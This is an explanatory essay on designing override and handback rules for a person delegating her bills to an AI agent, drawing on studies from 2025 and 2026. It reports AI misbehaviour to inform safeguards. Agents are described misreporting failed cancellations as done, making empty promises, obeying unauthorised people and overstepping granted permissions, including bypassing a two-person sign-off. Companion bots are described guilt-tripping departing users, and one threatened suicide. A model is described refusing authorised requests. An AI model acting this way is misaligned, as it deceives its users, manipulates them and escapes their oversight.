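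According to Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If the same is true of Maya, she will probably still know how to pay a bill in June but may have lost her sense of which bills are coming and which charges look wrong.

She may not notice, either. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI help overstated how well they did once the help was gone. The burden can grow even if her skill does not fade. Some recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) had become reluctant to do by hand what AI now did for them. One said of reading résumés, "I'm not going to read that."

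### Handing back in stages

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper about medical training, points out that the remedy for skills lost through disuse is, in principle, simply to start practising again. Maya could do this by taking back one part of her finances each week in May.

Splitting the work into stages helps if the first stage brings a large benefit for little effort and makes the later ones easier. Suppose that checking transactions has a burden of 2 and brings 6 of the total benefit of 16. On the day, it looks worth −2 + 0.5 × 6 = +1 to Maya, so she prefers doing it to cancelling, and a friction slightly above 1 is enough to stop her from postponing it. If the practice then cuts the remaining burden from 8 to 4, the rest of the takeover looks worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 = +1 as well. Splitting the work does not in itself weaken present bias. If Maya does a quarter of the work for a quarter of the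 benefit, that stage looks worth −2.5 + 0.5 × 4 = −0.5 on the day, and she would still rather cancel.

The evidence from pilots suggests that Maya should start with the tasks that need judgement. She could decide which bills need attention and look for wrong charges while the agent still makes the payments. When she gets stuck, the agent should explain rather than take over, because in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who asked for hints did about as well as those who had no AI.

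But each new stage is another chance to give up, and HabitLab's users became more likely to do nothing when the software kept asking them. So each stage should begin on its date unless Maya overrides it, and cancelling one should leave the others in place. If she can no longer do part of the work, she could name an accountant or a relative to take it over instead.

### One short postponement

A cap on delay seems like a compromise between a lock and free cancellation. Suppose Maya can postpone once, by a week, for any reason, and the handback is then locked. On 1 June, even if it is an ordinary evening, postponing looks worth 2.5 to her and taking over −2, so she postpones. If emergencies happened only on 1 June, she would end up with 5 whether or not there was one. If the burden in an emergency is 30 and the chance of one is p, a lock with no postponement is worth 6 − 20p, so allowing the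 postponement would be better whenever p was above 5%.

But 8 June can go wrong too, and by then she has used up her postponement. If an emergency is equally likely on that day, the plan is worth

5 × (1 − p) − 15 × p = 5 − 20p

which is always 1 less than the lock. The free week helps only if she saves it for when she needs it, and present bias makes that unlikely.

Maya should therefore combine the free week with an escape clause for documented emergencies. The free week would mainly serve people who can't document their reasons or would rather not explain them, such as someone waiting for biopsy results. The cap should apply to the total delay without documents, because a cap on each request would let her postpone indefinitely, a week at a time.

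### A weak default that people can strengthen

People often misjudge how strict a rule they need, so they should start with one that does little harm if it fails. A week's notice is a reasonable default, unlike a small fine, which may look just as mild. In John's model, a minimum penalty helps people who underestimate their bias if the penalty is high enough to work or to deter them from signing up. Otherwise, it only adds to their losses.

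Maya could then ask for a stricter rule, but it should take effect only if she confirms it a week later. In John's trial, 159 people signed up for the account with penalties, and bank staff came back a week later to collect the first deposit. Of those people, 45 (28%) did not pay it and so never started. The week's delay removed some people who had signed too quickly, though more than half of the rest still defaulted.

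Loosening the rule should take longer, perhaps 30 days, so that Maya cannot do it to avoid a handback due that evening. The best time to offer her a stricter rule is after her first handback, when she has seen how she behaves. The drawback is that with a weak default, some naive people will fail once before they learn that they need a stricter rule. That is tolerable for household bills, since Maya can set a new date, but failing once does more harm when the task involves a skill that fades while the AI stays in charge.

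### An end date for the override rule

The savers whose money stayed frozen had a target but no end date for the restriction. Maya could end up in a similar position if several documented emergencies delayed her handback until the following year. She would then be bound by a rule she had chosen for different bills, and her co-signer might be someone she no longer spoke to.

A strict rule should therefore expire, but not too soon after the planned handback. If it ended on 8 June, Maya could ignore the bills for a week and then cancel freely. If it ended on 31 December, she would have to ignore them for seven months, which would cost her much more. When the rule expired, any handback still pending would keep its date, and the default of a week's notice would apply.

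Maya would have to renew the stricter rule to keep it, whereas GAMSTOP continues a ban if the gambler does nothing. But Maya could lose much more under a rule that no longer fits her life than a gambler would under a ban, and if she forgets to renew the rule, she still has the week's notice.

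## What changes when an AI administers the rule

Every override rule needs someone to run it. For Maya's, someone has to keep the date, count the week's notice, contact her sister and make sure the agent stops paying the bills. In most of the schemes described so far, whoever ran the rule either had no stake in the outcome or gained if the restriction held. Researchers ran the phone experiments, GAMSTOP takes no bets, and the Philippine bank kept deposits for longer when customers could not withdraw them. Maya's rule would probably be run by the company whose agent she plans to dismiss, and perhaps by the agent itself.

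The evidence about how people behave should largely still apply when an AI administers the rule, because a chore looks different a week ahead regardless of who runs the waiting period. It is less safe to assume that the procedure will run as written. An AI might lose track of Maya's plan, talk her out of it, serve a company that wants her to stay, or do the paperwork that was supposed to slow her down.

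### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have tested override rules for AI delegation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people which everyday tasks they would give to an AI, but left to future research whether they keep the same limits on its authority after living with it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses "commitment devices", but uses the term for tools that enforce agreements between agents, not a user's own plans.

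The nearest evidence comes from people who lost control of an agent and wanted it back. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts such failures into 12 types. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, such as through a second device or an administrator. Limits typed into a prompt worked poorly because the agent weighed them against its other instructions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes students who supervised a general-purpose agent by watching it and reacting. The agent still sent an email without permission, which nearly all of the students regretted.

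These users at least wanted to step in. On 1 June Maya would be glad if the agent carried on, so she is much less likely to notice or correct a failure that leaves it in charge.

### Does the agent know who can cancel the plan?

Two studies from October 2026 give some idea of how far Maya could rely on an agent to keep her plan. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 1,440 episodes of a scripted workplace chat. In each episode, an employee asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. In most episodes, someone then cancels the request: the employee, a colleague the employee has put in charge of the matter, another colleague, a manager or a bot.

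The correct response follows from the rule that only the person who received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or by the company's policy, can release the assistant from it. The assistant's instructions stated this rule in half of the episodes.

Without the stated rule, the larger models tended to obey whoever spoke. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, the most accurate of the six, dropped the task in 83% of runs after an unauthorised colleague directly told it to. Smaller models often acknowledged a valid cancellation but still did the task when the condition was met. The table gives each result without the stated rule, then with it.

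| Model | Did the task after the employee cancelled it | Revived a cancelled task on a colleague's word | Correct responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% / 75% | 94% / 89% | 32% / 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% / 47% | 100% / 94% | 36% / 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% / 22% | 67% / 44% | 25% / 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% / 0% | 72% / 11% | 35% / 63% |
| gpt-6-luna | 8% / 36% | 72% / 44% | 29% / 49% |
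| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 50% / 81% |

All three kinds of mistake could affect Maya. If her partner can also write to the agent, he might tell it to cancel the handback, and it might comply without asking her. If she validly postpones because her mother is in hospital, the agent might acknowledge this and still hand the bills back on 1 June. The mistake in the middle column is the most worrying, because after Maya takes control back, her partner could return it to the agent with one message.

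Keeping a ledger of promises helped only in combination with the rule. When Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep one, four almost never carried out a cancelled task. But without the rule, all five recorded an unauthorised message as a valid cancellation in 42% to 85% of runs. With both the ledger and the rule, gpt-6-luna's accuracy rose from 49% to 83%.

These episodes had at most 29 steps, whereas Maya's plan has to last five months, and the products she can buy may use stronger models. But even an agent that followed the principle perfectly would not enforce her plan, because it made its promise to Maya, and under this principle she can release it at any moment. An override rule requires the agent to tell the person it made the promise to that she has to wait, which the study did not test. Models that treat a direct request as decisive seem poorly suited to enforcing such a rule.

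### Promises with nothing behind them

Maya might set up her plan by typing "Give me back the bills on 1 June", and the agent might say yes. The agent will then hand them back only if it can act on a later date and has scheduled the handback.

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent the next morning. They ran four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in five setups. In the simplest, the models had no tools, so they could do nothing after replying. They still promised a later action or claimed to have arranged one in 45.9% of responses. An automatic checker labelled the responses somewhat too strictly, but the rate would be at least 31.5% even after discounting every disputed case. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, though it also judged the answers.

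A scheduling tool cut the small models' failure rate to 14.8%. But they still didn't use a tool for 7.6% of the promises they could have kept with one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the models what they could and couldn't do between messages, instructing them to schedule an action or say no, and rewriting faulty replies before the user saw them. All three reduced empty promises when the models had no tools, but none got the models to use the scheduler reliably when they had it.

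Someone who misses a rent reminder will soon find out, but if Maya's handback never happens, her bills still get paid and she sees nothing unusual. In effect, her plan has been overridden without anyone asking for it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as broader permission than anyone had given them. An agent that took "keep on top of my bills" as permission to continue after 1 June would be making a similar mistake.

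### Talking Maya out of it

Unlike a form, an agent can argue with Maya. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to AI models for about seven minutes. Some models tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, while others discussed something neutral. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

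The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Maya is in a similar position on 1 June, since she already wants to cancel and needs only a little encouragement. A requirement to stick to factual information might not protect her much either, because the least effective of the eight strategies, which relied on information about the issue, still raised signing by 16.2 points. However, the participants were paid to have the conversation, and signing takes much less commitment than deciding who runs the household finances.

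A warning would not necessarily help either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored.

| How people chose | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
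| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was not statistically significant, so a notice telling Maya that the company profits if she stays may change little. The neutral chatbot did not do significantly better than the search engine, which suggests that the agent can safely tell Maya the handback is due, as long as it doesn't argue for cancelling.

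Persuasion weakens some override rules more than others. A friction of 5 was enough to stop a naive Maya from postponing when the takeover had a burden of 10. If the agent convinces her that the burden will be 12, taking over looks worth −12 + 8 = −4 and postponing looks worth 0.5 × (15 − 12) − 5 = −3.5, so she postpones. Exaggerating the burden by anything more than 1 is enough to make her do so. If she has to give a week's notice, the takeover still looks worth 0.5 × (16 − 12) = +2 on 25 May with the same exaggeration, and she keeps the plan. To make her cancel, the agent would have to convince her that the burden was above 16.

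Some AI products already try to stop people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user and say goodbye 1,200 times to six apps that offer friendship or romance. Five of the apps responded with guilt, pleading or similar tactics 37% of the time. The sixth, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

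In an experiment with 1,161 people, users stayed for another 16 seconds on average after a chatbot gave a neutral goodbye, and 98 seconds after it said "Before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. An agent could similarly tell Maya on 1 June that she should know something about her electricity bill first. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied 16 young adults who had been in relationships with AI companions. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

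Companion apps are an extreme case because their whole appeal is emotional, and an extra minute of chat is a much smaller effect than a cancelled handback. Neither study covered agents that manage money. Laws against such tactics have also concentrated on companions. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 American states with laws on companion chatbots by September. A bill published by the Washington State Legislature targets chatbots that feign distress when someone wants to end a conversation or delete an account. According to the National Law Review, Washington's rules on manipulation protect minors, and the law excludes systems used only for productivity. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that New York's newer law bans a dozen "unsafe" features, again for users under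 18. These protections do not cover an adult who uses a finance agent.

### What the company gains and what it owes

A company that sells agents usually has a reason to want Maya to cancel her plan to take back control of her bills. If she handles them herself, she may decide she no longer needs the subscription. An agent that handles her money can also steer her spending, and Salvi and colleagues note that models are expensive to run, which makes advertising and paid placement attractive.

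The company may also have reasons to make handbacks easy. A customer who keeps paying a flat monthly fee but delegates less reduces the company's computing costs. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactics that kept people chatting also made them more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, so a company that cares about its reputation might avoid obstructing handbacks. Still, Maya cannot tell from the outside which incentive is stronger, and her contract is unlikely to make that clear.

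*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the terms included a duty of loyalty to the user. They generally left users to bear the risk of relying on the product, through warnings about accuracy, disclaimers of warranty and limits on liability. Paying for a better subscription did not usually change this.

Greenwood, whose work was commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, argues that companies could accept more. Software firms that serve lawyers often agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because the firm's communications could otherwise lose legal protection. A company that builds a household agent could similarly promise in its terms to put the user first within a defined task. The most useful term for Maya would be a promise not to encourage overrides, similar to Australia's ban on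 betting companies offering people incentives to leave BetStop.

An agent may fail to fulfil a written duty. Greenwood gave a small model, GPT-4o-mini, such a contract and tested it on 40 consumer scenarios, of which it passed 33. Its failures included refusing requests that it had authority to carry out, which in Maya's case could mean blocking a legitimate override.

### An agent can do the paperwork

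The half-evening of form-filling meant to discourage Maya from cancelling would not discourage an AI. The best evidence is *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), which tested whether 17 open-weight models would cancel subscriptions despite shaming messages, discount offers, a suggestion to pause and an exit survey. Nine of the models completed the cancellation every time.

If Maya's agent could do the same with her override form, it might do nine tenths of the work and reduce the friction from 5 to 0.5. Postponing would then look worth 2.5 − 0.5 = +2 on 1 June, and she would do it without much thought. Asking her for written reasons would not help, since the agent can draft those too.

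Some agents also reported failures as successes. In the obstructed runs, 440 attempts ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of them the agent told the user that the subscription had been cancelled. If Maya were in the hospital and asked the agent to file an emergency postponement, it might fail to file it but tell her that it had. She should get confirmation directly from the system that records the request.

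When the user had ruled out discounts and pauses in advance, no agent accepted either in any of 1,343 obstructed runs. Without that instruction, agents accepted them in 168 of 1,343 runs, nearly all with three of the models. If Maya has a rival company's agent help her leave, she should tell it beforehand to refuse any offer meant to make her stay.

The same ability could make her plan easier to keep. An agent could collect the account details, list every bill with its due date and arrange the password changes. Suppose this cut the burden of taking over from 10 to 5. On 1 June, taking over would look worth −5 + 8 = +3 and postponing 0.5 × (15 − 5) = +5, so friction just above 2 would stop a naive Maya from postponing, where before it had to be just above 4.5. The agent should still leave her the tasks that need judgement. A company has less reason to build this than to build a tool that fills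 in override forms, so this help is worth asking for before signing up.

### Keeping the rule outside the agent

These findings support several design choices, though nobody has tested them for handback plans. The main one is that the most important parts of the rule should not depend on the agent's memory or goodwill. Chan and colleagues make a similar case for agents in general. They compare training an AI to behave well with teaching people to drive, and note that roads also have traffic lights and speed cameras. They think tools that let a user intervene would be useful even if few people adopted them, which suits Maya because she cannot wait for an industry standard.

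The date and the waiting clock should therefore be stored in a system that the agent can read but not change. That system should record who asked for an override and when, since the models needed both an accurate record and a rule about who could change it. Maya should be able to check the date there herself instead of relying on what the agent tells her.

Maya's agent could also approve its own extension if it can read her email and the link for her sister's consent arrives there. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* mentions a similar case at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, where a two-person sign-off failed because the agent had inherited the authority that was supposed to enforce it. The system should contact Maya's sister directly, and both women should confirm with a face or fingerprint scan, in case the sister also has an agent that answers her messages.

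It should also contact the sister only about overrides. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends some deliberate friction in human oversight but warns that people who get too many requests may start approving them without thinking.

Above all, the agent's access should lapse on 1 June unless a valid override extends it. The handback then doesn't depend on the agent taking any action. This is also gentler than having an AI refuse a competent adult's instruction, because the agent no longer has access to the accounts.

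A calculation shows when a lapse is safer. Suppose that a rule working as intended gives Maya 6 on an ordinary day and 5 in an emergency, when she postpones by a week. Let f be the chance that the mechanism fails and p the chance of an emergency. If the agent has to carry out the handback, a failure leaves it in charge and Maya gets 0, so failures cost her on average

f × [6 × (1 − p) + 5 × p] = f × (6 − p)

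If access lapses automatically, a failure matters only in an emergency, when the extension does not go through. She then gets −14 instead of 5, a loss of 19, so failures cost on average

f × 19p

The lapse is better if p is below 30%. With a 10% chance of failure and a 5% chance of an emergency, Maya loses about 0.1 from failures under a lapse and 0.6 if the agent has to act. Failures are also easier to correct under a lapse, because when she needs the agent she will notice that it has stopped.

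A lapse needs a rule for payments in progress. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that takeover controls let users reassert their authority without waiting for the agent to involve them, but that designers must decide whether the agent should stop at once or finish the current step. Maya's agent should finish any payment it has already sent, start no new ones, and leave her a list of the payments it finished and the ones it did not start.

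Moving the rule out of the agent protects Maya from the agent's mistakes, but not from the company's interests if the same company runs the new system. Her bank would be a better place for the rule, because it could refuse access to any agent until the waiting period ended. This would also stop her from hiring a competitor's agent on 1 June. Banks already detect some personal agents, although one that signs in with Maya's password may look like Maya. But another organisation would learn about her plan, and she would have to trust its software too.

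### The case for letting the agent judge

An agent that has spent five months with Maya might be able to tell an impulse from a good reason better than a form can. It may know from her messages that her mother is in hospital, without asking for a document. It may also notice that she always wants to cancel things late at night and regrets it the next morning. Unlike her sister, it is always available, and she might tell it about a biopsy that she has kept from her family.

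If an AI co-signer judged well, the gain could be large. If it approved 5% of impulsive requests and refused 5% of genuine ones, the same calculation as for Maya's sister would make the plan worth 5.7 − 6.4p. That is better than a week's notice once the chance of a sudden emergency is above about 2%, compared with 12.5% when her sister was the co-signer. But if the company's interests or Maya's pleading raised the share of impulsive requests the AI approved to 40%, the plan would be worth 3.6 − 4.3p, and the threshold would rise to about 15%.

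Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth. Larger models tend to obey whoever speaks to them directly, which suggests that they would approve too often. The agent also helps to shape the wishes it would be judging. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether an AI should satisfy people's immediate preferences or challenge them for their long-term benefit, and how people can keep making up their own minds when a system is constantly influencing what they want. If Maya has come to believe over five months that she is hopeless with money, the agent may have contributed to that belief and would then count it as a genuine change in her values.

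The agent that runs her finances should therefore neither advise her on the override nor act as co-signer. It could still show her the unedited reasons she wrote in January. If she wants an AI's opinion, she could ask an AI from another company that gains nothing from her decision, and let her sister have the final say.

That second AI could also earn a larger role. For the first few handbacks, it could privately record whether it would have approved each request. At a calm review some weeks later, Maya would say which requests she was glad to have made before seeing the AI's answers. The comparison would need many requests to be reliable, so a company or research group would have to collect these records from many users.
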